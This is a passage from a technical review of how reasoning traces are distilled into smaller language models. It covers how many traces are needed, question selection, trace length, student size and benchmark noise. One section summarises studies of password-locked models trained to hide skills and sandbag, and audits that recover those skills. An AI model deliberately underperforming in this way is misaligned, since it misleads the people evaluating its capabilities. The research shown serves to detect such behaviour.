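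Smaller students gained much less. NovaSky reports "only modest improvements" for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, which often repeated themselves. In its one numerical example, a 14-billion-parameter programming model went from 42.6% to 46.3% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Bespoke Labs' 7-billion-parameter student improved somewhat more, from 10.0% to 20.0% on AIME 2024 and from 33.3% to 37.8% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's distilled student of the same size scored far higher on AIME, with 43.3% in Bespoke Labs' test and 55.5% in DeepSeek-AI's. That is a gap of at least 23 points, whereas the 32-billion-parameter student trained on 17,000 traces came within ten points of DeepSeek's on either measurement.

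### Students with a head start

Some of the highest scores from small training sets belong to students that were already reasoning models. *Beyond Scaling Law* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), by a team from ZTE and China Mobile, presents a method that needs fewer than a thousand traces. It reports that the resulting model, NTele-R1, scored 81.9% on AIME 2024, above both R1 and its teacher, QwQ-32B, after training on 965 traces for about 230 of the s1 questions. However, the student was DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, which had already trained on some 800,000 examples and scored 65.6%, so the 965 traces added only about 16 points.

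Two other models in the comparison, Light-R1-32B-DS (3,000 examples) and AReaL-boba-SFT-32B (200 examples), scored 74.8% and 70.6%, but they also started from the same DeepSeek student. The 200 traces raised that student's score by five points, which is still interesting but very different from bringing a model without its earlier distillation to 70%.

Wu and colleagues also measured how much the head start helps. They trained three students on 1,000 traces from R1 or QwQ-32B on the s1 questions. The third student is phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. All scores are percentages.

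| Student | New traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 17.5 | 10.0 | 48.5 |
| | 1,000 from R1 | 57.1 | 46.9 | 62.6 |
| | 1,000 from QwQ-32B | 67.5 | 61.0 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B | None | 65.6 | 53.5 | 62.1 |
| | 1,000 from R1 | 74.0 | 65.8 | 64.7 |
| | 1,000 from QwQ-32B | 79.6 | 73.2 | 67.2 |
| phi-4 | None | 17.9 | 17.3 | 51.0 |
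| | 1,000 from R1 | 42.9 | 32.9 | 62.5 |
| | 1,000 from QwQ-32B | 50.6 | 41.7 | 58.6 |

With QwQ-32B as the teacher, the already distilled student scored 12 points higher than the plain Qwen student on both AIME exams. The earlier distillation was therefore valuable, and a project that counts only its own thousand traces leaves out that training.

The table also contains some of the best evidence that small sets work. The plain Qwen student trained on 1,000 QwQ traces scored higher on all three tests than DeepSeek's student did before any further training. With 1,000 traces from R1, a teacher closer to the one DeepSeek-AI used, the plain student was 8.5 points behind on AIME 2024, 6.6 behind on AIME 2025 and level on GPQA. The comparison is not controlled, because the two datasets cover different mixes of subjects and Wu and colleagues made ten passes over theirs, several times as many as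 DeepSeek-AI. They also measured DeepSeek's student seven points lower on AIME 2024 than DeepSeek-AI did. Still, the figures add to the evidence that competition mathematics needed far fewer than 800,000 examples.

Phi-4 gained 25 to 33 points on AIME 2024, which suggests that NovaSky's disappointing results with 14-billion-parameter students do not apply to every model of that size. NovaSky reports figures only for a programming model on a programming test.

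In the NTele-R1 project, the final refinements made little difference. Training on all 1,000 QwQ traces gave 79.6% on AIME 2024, and training on only the 237 that were correct and hard gave 79.4%. Adding varied solutions to those hard questions, for 965 traces in total, gave 81.9%. These differences are smaller than one AIME problem. Wu and colleagues also generated more traces than they trained on. They sampled 1,000 from each of four candidate teachers before choosing QwQ-32B, then sampled each question repeatedly to find different solutions.

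### How much to trust the small-set results

It is now fairly well established that training on about a thousand examples can raise a 32-billion-parameter chat model from below 30% on AIME 2024 to 50% or more. Several teams have done this, using different teachers and different questions. Muennighoff and colleagues also gave the original Qwen model 64 attempts at each question and took the majority answer, but it still scored lower than s1, the version they had trained.

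Part of the apparent benefit of careful selection may come from training on old exam questions that resemble the tests. More than a third of the s1 set came directly from AIME, MATH and GPQA. It contained no test questions, but its problems had the same style and form of answer. LIMO's pool also included past AIME papers. LIMO's results on other tests suggest that this resemblance doesn't explain all of the improvement. Ye and colleagues included no Chinese-language problems in the training set, but when they tested the model on problems in Chinese, it scored 75.4% on a 2024 Chinese high-school competition, compared with 27.3% before this training.

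Another possibility is that Qwen2.5 may have been trained on the test questions. The AIME 2024 exams took place at the start of February 2024, and their problems and solutions were on public websites months before Qwen2.5 came out. Muennighoff and colleagues removed any training question that shared a sequence of more than eight words or symbols with a test question, but this only cleaned the thousand examples, not the data Qwen's developer had used in earlier training. If that data included the answers, a few traces might be enough to help the model recall them, and the result would be weak evidence about skills whose tests are not on the internet.

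AIME 2025 offers a partial check on whether prior exposure to the questions inflated these scores, because it took place after the release of Qwen2.5. s1 fell from 50.0% on the 2024 papers to 26.7% on the 2025 ones, while s1.1, with the same student and the same questions, fell only from 56.7% to 50.0%. Prior exposure to AIME 2024 would have helped both models, so it cannot explain why s1 fell so much further. Part of s1's drop came from ending its reasoning too early, since budget forcing raised its 2025 score to 36.7%. The drop is also not limited to Qwen models. When Wu and colleagues trained on QwQ traces, the Qwen student scored 6.5 points lower on the 2025 papers than on the 2024 ones, and phi-4, from a different developer, scored 9 points lower. R1 also scored about ten points lower, so the 2025 exam was probably just harder.

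The Qwen student gained 37 to 51 points on an exam it could not have seen in training, so memory of the exact problems seems unlikely to account for most of the gain. We cannot tell from the 2025 papers how much Qwen had already learned from similar problems with worked solutions, and the low trace count may depend on that earlier learning. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B, an older model of the same size and design whose training data was poorer in mathematics and code, on their 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1% for Qwen2.5.

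## Controlled experiments on the number and kind of traces

LIMO and s1 mainly aimed to build a good model from little data. Other researchers have tried to find out which properties of the data matter by changing one at a time (the number of traces, their length, or the correctness of their steps) while keeping the student the same. Many score their students on AIME 2024, so it helps to know how large a difference on that test has to be to be meaningful.

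### How much of an AIME score is luck

Suppose that a student would solve half of all possible AIME-style problems, and that it attempts 30 of them once each. Writing p for its true score and N for the number of problems, the standard error of the measured score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091$$

or about 9 points. In 95% of such tests, the student would score somewhere between 32% and 68%.

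Part of this error comes from which problems happen to be on the paper, and part from luck in answering them. Two students who sit the same paper share the first part, so for the narrower question of which one is better at those 30 problems, only the second part matters. It is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{answers}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)}$$

where p_i is the student's chance of solving problem i. Problems that the student always solves or never solves add nothing to the sum.

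*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates by difficulty, which we can use to estimate the error. Its 32-billion-parameter student, trained on 1,000 traces, nearly always solved 14 of the problems, almost never solved 4, and solved the other 12 about 28% of the time. From these rates, the formula gives an error of about 6 points for a single run, and averaging over several runs reduces it. The last column below gives the smallest gap between two similar students that would occur by luck in answering less than one time in twenty.

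| Attempts per problem | Standard error of one score | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 points | 16 points |
| 3 | 3 points | 9 points |
| 8 | 2 points | 6 points |
| 32 | 1 point | 3 points |

The choice of random seed in training seems to add little variation to the scores. When Sun and colleagues repeated some training runs with four different seeds, the scores had standard deviations of 0.8 to 3.7 points. With eight attempts per problem, randomness in the students' answers alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2 points.

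They also retested other teams' models and measured 35.8% for s1. Muennighoff and colleagues had reported 50.0% from a single run without budget forcing. Chance and different test settings could both have contributed to the gap.

### The number of traces

For their main experiment, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on between 100 and 20,000 of R1's correct mathematics traces, making five passes over the data each time. They sorted the AIME 2024 problems into four tiers by how well existing models had done on them. Problems counted as easy if the student solved them more than half the time before training (4 problems), and as medium if students like s1.1 and LIMO did (10 problems). Models scored below 10% on the 4 extremely hard problems, and the remaining 12 were classed as hard.

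| Traces | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely hard | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| 200 | 78.1 | 58.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 | 55.7 |
| 2,000 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 59.6 |
| 5,000 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 62.9 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 0.0 | 66.7 |
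| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 | 63.8 |

The medium problems account for most of the early gain. A thousand traces were enough for them, as expected from how the tier was defined, but performance rose abruptly, from 9% with 100 traces to 59% with 200.

The student trained on 100 traces did worse than it had before training, which may be because it trained too little. With five passes and 32 examples per update, 100 traces give only about 16 updates, compared with more than 3,000 for 20,000 traces. Kopiczko and colleagues got good results from 400 traces by repeating them 128 times, so this curve probably understates what a few hundred traces can do.

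On the hard problems, the score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of traces, rising 28 points between 100 and 1,000 traces and 24 between 1,000 and 10,000. Sun and colleagues say that it then levels off at about 65%. They base this on one public model, OpenThinker2-32B, which scored 64.6% after training on about a million traces from a different mix. OpenThinker-32B, trained on 114,000 traces, scored 47.9%. Each of these scores can be off by up to five points, so a flat stretch from 5,000 to 114,000 traces followed by a rise would fit the data just as well. R1, the teacher, scored 78.1%.

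Sun and colleagues attribute the slow progress on hard problems to unreliable steps. The student's chance of solving a whole problem is the product of its chances of getting each step right. At 95% per step, a ten-step solution succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. To check this, they split one geometry problem into four sub-questions. LIMO solved each of the first three at least 87.5% of the time but the last only 25%. Multiplying its four rates gives 19%, not far from the 12.5% it scored on the whole problem. In a problem about a tetrahedron, the obstacle was a laborious volume calculation, which LIMO got right in none of eight attempts and s1.1 in two.

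The student trained on a thousand traces could often find the right approach but could not carry it out reliably. It solved 86.7% of the problems at least once when given 32 attempts at each, while R1 solved 90.0% with eight attempts.

More traces did not help with the extremely hard problems, which R1 solved only 9.4% of the time. One problem is to find the probability that a randomly colored octagon can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. Counting by the number of blue corners works, but R1 repeatedly attempted a more complicated method, so a student model trained on its traces has no examples of the better approach.

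DeepSeek-AI trained only on its full dataset, so these results provide some evidence of how smaller datasets compare. In the same tests, DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter student, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 64.2% on AIME 2024. Training on 10,000 traces was therefore enough to match it, at least in competition mathematics.

Performance keeps improving up to a larger number of traces when the questions cover more subjects. In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) had R1 answer questions from a pool of 2.8 million covering science, engineering, medicine, law and other fields, then trained student models of two sizes on random samples of the traces.

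| Traces | Llama-3.1-8B: GPQA Diamond | Llama-3.1-8B: MATH-500 | Llama-3.3-70B: GPQA Diamond | Llama-3.3-70B: MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37.1 | 57.8 | 63.5 | 86.3 |
| 10,000 | 37.6 | 61.3 | 65.6 | 87.4 |
| 100,000 | 42.5 | 67.5 | 67.6 | 88.5 |
| 500,000 | 48.3 | 72.3 | not tested | not tested |

The smaller student scored 29.0% on GPQA Diamond before training. It gained 8 points from the first thousand traces and another 11 from the next 499,000, with no sign of leveling off. The researchers averaged over 24 attempts per question, so luck in answering explains little of the gain. Yet with 500,000 traces it still scored 15 points below the larger student with 1,000, so the larger student's earlier training mattered more on this test than 500 times as many traces.

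A weak teacher can also limit what additional traces achieve. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues on the NovaSky team trained the Qwen 32-billion-parameter student on traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. On OlympiadBench, a large set of competition problems, the student scored 57.3% with 7,000 traces and 56.7% with 17,000. The teacher scored 58.1%, so the student had almost matched it after 7,000 traces.

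### Choosing the questions and the teacher

s1's advantage over a random thousand traces rested on a few AIME problems. Sun and colleagues tested selection under conditions no real project would have, by using the exam itself as a guide. For each of the 12 hard problems, they took the 90 most similar questions from their pool, about a thousand in all. The resulting student scored 33.6% on the hard tier, compared with 28.4% for a random thousand. That difference is within the noise, and doubling the random set to 2,000 gave 38.5%.

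Training on a set chosen to resemble both the medium and the hard problems gave an overall score of 56.0%, about the same as the random set's 55.7%, while the thousand least similar questions gave 49.6%. With 32 attempts per problem, the six-point loss is too large to be noise. Avoiding irrelevant questions therefore helped, but looking for especially relevant ones brought no measurable benefit.

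The branch of mathematics mattered only a little. Students trained on a thousand traces from a single branch scored between 51.0% (calculus) and 58.6% (geometry). AIME does not test calculus, so the calculus score shows that students can apply what they learn from traces to other branches.

The choice of teacher made a much larger difference. In Sun and colleagues' tests, s1, which was trained on Gemini's traces, scored 35.8%, while s1.1, which was trained on R1's traces for the same questions, scored 56.3%. This 20.5-point gap is more than three times the gap required for eight attempts in the table above.

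Li, Emad and colleagues repeated the comparison between careful and random selection on Llama-3.1-8B. Training on a random thousand of their traces gave 37.1% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 36.9% for the s1 questions with R1's traces and 34.0% for LIMO's 817 examples. On MATH-500, the three ranked in a different order and scored within three points of each other.

With 10,000 traces, selection helped slightly. The best method, keeping questions on which R1 and an ordinary chat model gave different answers (a rough sign of difficulty), raised the GPQA score from 37.6% to 39.7%. Using 100,000 random traces instead raised it to 42.5%. With 500,000 traces, the same selection method scored 45.2%, compared with 48.3% for random selection. Spreading the questions evenly over subjects lowered the score to 32.7% at 10,000 traces; an even spread had also hurt s1.

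As with s1, selecting by disagreement or by trace length saves on training but not on collecting traces.

The type of question matters far more than any of these filters when the test is specialized. Li, Emad and colleagues also trained the small Llama student on 10,000 traces from OpenThoughts3, which is mostly mathematics, code and science. It scored 72.3% on MATH-500, the same as with 500,000 of their own general-purpose traces. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 33.9%, compared with 37.6% when trained on 10,000 of the general-purpose traces.

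### Wrong answers and scrambled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues damaged traces on purpose to find out which parts the student needs. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on altered versions of 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. Some alterations changed the content, by replacing digits with random ones or deleting sentences with words such as "wait". To change the structure, they had a language model divide each trace into steps, then shuffled the steps, deleted them or replaced them with steps from unrelated problems. They also trained the student on the same number of traces that ended in a wrong answer.

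| Training traces | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 84.8 | 16.7 | 67.5 | 47.6 | 54.2 |
| Correct and unaltered | 89.2 | 40.0 | 77.5 | 58.5 | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 88.6 | 30.0 | 77.5 | 56.1 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits random | 85.6 | 30.0 | 77.5 | 54.8 | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 5.4 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
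| All "wait"-type sentences removed | 86.6 | 33.3 | 77.5 | 54.4 | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8 | 23.3 | 70.0 | 49.1 | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, solution kept | 79.2 | 13.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced by unrelated ones | 77.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 41.1 | 44.5 |

Every AIME score in the table corresponds to a whole number of problems, which suggests a single run. Training on wrong answers lowered the AIME score by ten points, but that is only three problems and could be luck. On MATH-500, which is more reliable, the loss was only 0.6 points. Wrong answers did little harm in this experiment, which supports the s1 team's decision to keep them. However, a trace that ends in a wrong answer may still be mostly correct, and the two training sets probably contained different problems.

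The damage from disordered steps is much better established. Shuffling the steps lowered scores by 7 points on MATH-500 and 9 on OlympiadBench, and inserting unrelated steps lowered them by 12 and 17. These students still wrote long responses full of phrases typical of reasoning. The student trained on shuffled traces began over 92% of its responses with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before it had written anything to reconsider.

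The paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", overstates its results. Content mattered a great deal once every digit was random. The student also already knew arithmetic, so it could tolerate traces with many wrong sums. A student learning an unfamiliar procedure would lack that prior knowledge, and the experiment did not test one.

### Shorter traces

If the order of steps matters more than their exact content, shortening traces may lose little. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim of this kind in *Concise Reasoning, Big Gains*. They had R1 judge how hard each OpenThoughts question was and rewrite its own trace to a suitable length. The resulting dataset, LiteCoT, has 100,000 traces averaging 720 tokens. The students they trained on it, called Liter, are compared here with DeepSeek's distilled students of the same sizes.

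| Size | Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Liter | 36.7 | 87.2 | 35.4 |
| | DeepSeek | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| 7B | Liter | 53.3 | 93.8 | 53.3 |
| | DeepSeek | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| 32B | Liter | 76.7 | 96.6 | 63.6 |
| | DeepSeek | 72.6 | 95.2 | 62.1 |

Wu, Shi and colleagues say that 100,000 short traces outperform 800,000 long ones. The AIME differences are too small to establish this, since the Liter scores appear to come from single runs. But even a tie would be remarkable, because LiteCoT, the short-trace dataset, contains about 72 million tokens, a sixtieth of DeepSeek's training data.

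The paper is inconsistent about these figures, as it also gives 74.2% for Liter-32B on AIME 2024 and 48.0% for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. The saving applies only to training, because R1 had to generate all 100,000 long traces before it could shorten them.

In a more controlled comparison, Wu, Shi and colleagues trained six students on the long and short versions of the same 25,000 traces. All six did better with the short versions, by 4 to 11 points on average over eleven tests. Some students scored so low after training on the long traces that something other than length probably contributed. Llama-3.1-8B scored 26.8% on a test of school arithmetic after training on long traces and 73.7% after training on short ones. A likely cause is that some long traces were cut off during training. The published settings for one of the students limit training examples to 8,192 tokens, and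 OpenThoughts traces average about 6,800. If the same limit applied to the long traces, many would have lost their endings, and training on traces without endings badly hurt the students in s1's experiments.

Griot and colleagues reached the opposite result with more runs and much larger tests. Two instruction-tuned models rewrote the traces of two teachers to 9–21% of their original length. Across four students with 0.8 to 20 billion parameters, full traces gave the highest accuracy in all 14 comparisons. With Qwen3.5-397B as the teacher and LoRA training, the 9-billion-parameter student scored 86.2% with full traces, and 83.0% and 81.5% with the two compressed versions.

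In return, the compressed sets had only 12% to 30% as many tokens as the full traces, and training ran 2.0 to 7.6 times faster. The students' own responses became 3 to 19 times shorter. Griot and colleagues also tested full traces cut off at the length of the more heavily compressed ones. For the two smaller students, traces compressed by rewriting mostly worked better than the cut ones, so the benefit did not come only from having fewer tokens.

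All students made one pass over the data, so those with compressed traces also received much less training. The experiment did not give any students more short traces to make up the difference, which is the comparison a developer with a fixed budget would want. The tests were also mostly easier than AIME. Still, this is the stronger evidence on trace length when the number of traces is equal, and students trained on full-length traces scored a few points higher.

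In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed steps from the middle of each trace, about 20% of all tokens, and left the remaining wording unchanged. The table shows the full version first and the trimmed version second.

| Student and data | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, s1.1 set | 64.4 → 68.9 | 62.0 → 62.3 | 94.1 → 94.4 |
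| Qwen3-8B-Base, 100,000 OpenThoughts3 traces | 50.0 → 52.2 | 53.9 → 56.4 | 93.5 → 93.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 100,000 OpenThoughts3 traces | 36.7 → 40.0 | 48.7 → 49.0 | 91.6 → 91.1 |

The AIME gains of two to five points are too small to show a real improvement, because the scores appear to be averages of three runs. It is safer to conclude that removing a fifth of the text did no visible harm. The choice of text mattered, since keeping only the ends of the traces lowered the 8-billion-parameter student's MATH score by six points.

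Hwang and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 compress the s1.1 traces. The student's average over the three tests fell from 73.5% to 60.1%, a much larger loss than Griot and colleagues found. Rewriting a trace is evidently riskier than trimming it, and LiteCoT's success with rewriting may depend on its particular method.

On science questions, a student can get part of the benefit of distillation without any reasoning traces. When Li, Emad and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on only the final responses from 10,000 of R1's outputs, it scored 34.0% on GPQA Diamond. That is five points above its score before training and less than four points below its score with full traces.

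### Student size

Small students may need a different kind of trace. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten students in two passes on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long traces, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short, ordinary solutions. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | Difference |
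|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 |

Each student answered each question only once, and two of the five tests have 40 problems or fewer, so most of the individual differences could be due to chance. The losses of the 1.5-billion-parameter student and the gains of the 32-billion-parameter one are large enough to trust. The overall pattern is also credible, because all five students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions and all five larger ones did better with long traces.

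Size may partly be a proxy for knowledge. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already specialized in mathematics had a much smaller disadvantage with long traces than the general-purpose model of the same size. Such specialization may also explain why DeepSeek's smallest student did well with long traces. Li, Yue and colleagues also found that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9% when trained on one long trace for every four short solutions, higher than with either kind alone.

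Their experiment used only 7,500 problems and two passes, so it doesn't show that small students can't learn from long traces. With about 283,000 traces, Griot and colleagues' smallest student did best when trained on full-length ones, though it didn't always stop when it should have. After full retraining on one compressed set, it hit the length limit on 23.1% of questions, even though its typical response was short. Small students can therefore fail to stop even when trained on short traces.

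A large student does not always benefit either. Li, Cao and colleagues trained eight students of 7 to 32 billion parameters on the same 17,000 traces from R1, and found that Gemma2-27B and Llama-3.1-8B gained little on OlympiadBench. Before the training, they had let each student answer every question many times and counted a question as solved if any answer was correct. The students whose scores rose little with extra attempts were the same ones that gained little from the traces.

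## Why a few traces can suffice and when they cannot

According to the elicitation hypothesis, a model learns facts and individual reasoning steps during pretraining, its first training on vast amounts of text, and traces teach it when to use them. Traces would then mainly teach a student to do reliably what it can already do occasionally, so students that gain little from extra attempts may also gain little from traces.

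### From LIMA to LIMO

The idea that a few examples can suffice predates reasoning models. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues trained a chat model called LIMA on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers. They concluded that a model gets almost all of its knowledge from pretraining and needs only a few examples to learn how to present it. Muennighoff and colleagues cited this work after finding that another 58,000 traces brought no clear benefit to their model, s1.

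Ye and colleagues added two conditions for competition problems, which take more than a good style of answer. The student must already have the relevant knowledge, and the examples must show at length how to apply it step by step. They argue that if both conditions are met, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the task's difficulty. They think recent models meet the first condition in mathematics, because Llama 3's developer used 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning, twice the size of Llama 2's entire training set. Their best evidence is that an older student model, Qwen1.5, which had been trained on less mathematics, did poorly after training on the same examples.

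Ye and colleagues suggest that a few examples could bring out any reasoning skill, however complex, under these conditions. This version of the hypothesis is hard to test because one can explain any failure by saying the student lacked the knowledge. A proper test has to establish what the student could do before training.

### Skills that researchers hid on purpose

Researchers can be sure that a model has a skill if they hide the skill themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned the locked models on good demonstrations without the password and measured how much of the hidden skill returned.

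In programming and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough for the locked models to recover most of the skill. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a written solution. When the demonstrations came from a weak model, the locked models recovered only part of the skill, no matter how many they trained on.

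*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, found the same with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every locked model. It also sometimes raised the scores of models that had never been locked, which suggests that ordinary models have some unused ability too. Demonstrations of other tasks, on which the locked models had performed normally, did not restore their performance on the test task.

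So one example can be enough when the skill is intact. But the lock is a shallow change that researchers made at the end of training, and Taylor and colleagues warn that locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform for other reasons. Ordinary chat models do seem harder to elicit, since Sun and colleagues found that 100 traces did not improve Qwen2.5-32B at all. Part of the difference is that Greenblatt and colleagues made many passes over their few demonstrations. Still, Qwen could probably already do the individual steps but had to learn the habit of linking them over thousands of tokens.

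### Steering a base model towards reasoning

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences in reasoning traces into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they searched the base model, which had no reasoning training, for a pattern of internal activity that would produce that behavior when they added it.

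They then let the base model write solutions with a reasoning model running alongside. Wherever the two would choose different next tokens, they used the reasoning model's internal activity to choose which pattern to add. If the base model can already perform the steps and only fails to use them at the right time, this should close most of the gap between the two models. The table shows MATH-500 results, in percent, for three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B.

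| Training of the reasoning model | Base model | Base model with steering | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
| Distillation (DeepSeek's student) | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |
| Fine-tuning on traces, then reinforcement learning (QwQ-32B) | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14 |

Across three mathematics tests, steering closed an average of 76% of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but that figure seems to include QwQ-32B, and the four purely distilled students average about 8%. They conclude that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use steps it already has, and that distillation also teaches it new ones.

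This is evidence against the simplest form of the elicitation hypothesis in the case of distillation, which the hypothesis is supposed to explain, but it is not decisive. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their steering method may just be worse at capturing the changes that distillation makes. Their distilled students had also trained on 800,000 examples, and they did not test one trained on a thousand, which might have changed much less.

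The results by size fit the hypothesis better. Steering did almost nothing for the two smallest distilled pairs, but closed roughly 15% to 20% of the gap for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter pairs. Larger base models may already have more of the steps that appear in a teacher's traces, which would help explain why they learn more from a few traces.

### Accuracy and capability

Another way to find out what a student can already do is to give it many attempts. If a model solves question i with probability p_i on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

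$$p_{i,k} = 1 - (1 - p_i)^k$$

and pass@k is the average of this over all questions. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, call the average of p_i a model's accuracy and use pass@k with a large k, usually 256, to measure its capability, meaning the range of questions it can solve at all. A question that a model fails 256 times in a row is one on which, with 95% confidence, its chance per attempt is below 1.2%.

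Accuracy and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Kim and colleagues give an example with three questions. A model that solves them with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003 has an accuracy of 60% and a pass@256 of about 85%. A model that solves each with probability 0.5 has a lower accuracy, 50%, but a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%.

Kim and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B show that a model can gain a lot of accuracy without learning new facts. Reinforcement learning on 7,500 mathematics questions, with no teacher, raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 60.6% to 74.2%, while pass@256 stayed at 97%. They then fine-tuned the original model on correct answers to the same questions. Training on its own answers raised its test score by less than one point, but training on the reinforcement-learning model's answers raised it by almost 12, to about that model's level. Those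 answers could teach the student a better way of working, even though everything in them came from the student itself and its training questions.

To see what a stronger teacher adds, they compared the original model with two distilled versions. One was DeepSeek's smallest student. They trained the other, a "reasoning-only" student, on QwQ-32B's correct traces, using only questions the original model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. They expected this student to learn the teacher's methods without gaining new knowledge.

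The reasoning-only student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but its advantage over the original model on both MATH-500 and AIME 2025 shrank and eventually disappeared as the number of attempts grew. DeepSeek's student stayed ahead throughout. Its pass@256 on AIME 2025 was 70.0%, compared with 56.7% for the original model, which did no better with 512 attempts.

The reasoning-only student even stopped solving some of the hardest questions. Of 18 MATH-500 questions that the original model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, the reasoning-only student never solved 7 of them, and DeepSeek's student never solved 2.

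Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends capability only when it brings in new knowledge. They show that the two students differ, but not that knowledge is the reason. DeepSeek's student trained on more than 25 times as many examples, which came from a different teacher and included much harder problems. Because of any of these differences, it could have learned better methods for hard questions without learning new facts. A better control would have been a third student, trained on an equally small set of traces for questions the original model never solved. The AIME difference is also only four problems, and the experiments cover only mathematics and models with up to 3 billion parameters.

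Pass@k is also hard to use outside mathematics. On a four-option test such as GPQA, 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time, so a high pass@k there is almost no evidence of what a model knows. Even on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time.

### Teaching a student facts it lacks

Traces can't elicit a fact the student doesn't hold, so they have to supply it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much repetition this takes. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies and calculated how much information the models stored, in bits (one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Models trained on each fact 1,000 times, mostly in varied wording, stored about 2 bits per parameter, while those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1.

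These figures describe models filled to capacity, so a new fact doesn't necessarily take a hundred exposures. A student being fine-tuned probably has unused capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all of English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) puts capacity higher, at 3.6 bits per parameter. By a less generous estimate, cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes.

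Fine-tuning can teach a model facts, but Gekhman and others reported in 2024 that this makes it more likely to get wrong what it previously got right. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced that result and looked for the cause. They questioned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model repeatedly to find 8,000 facts it always got right and 8,000 it never got right, then trained it on both sets.

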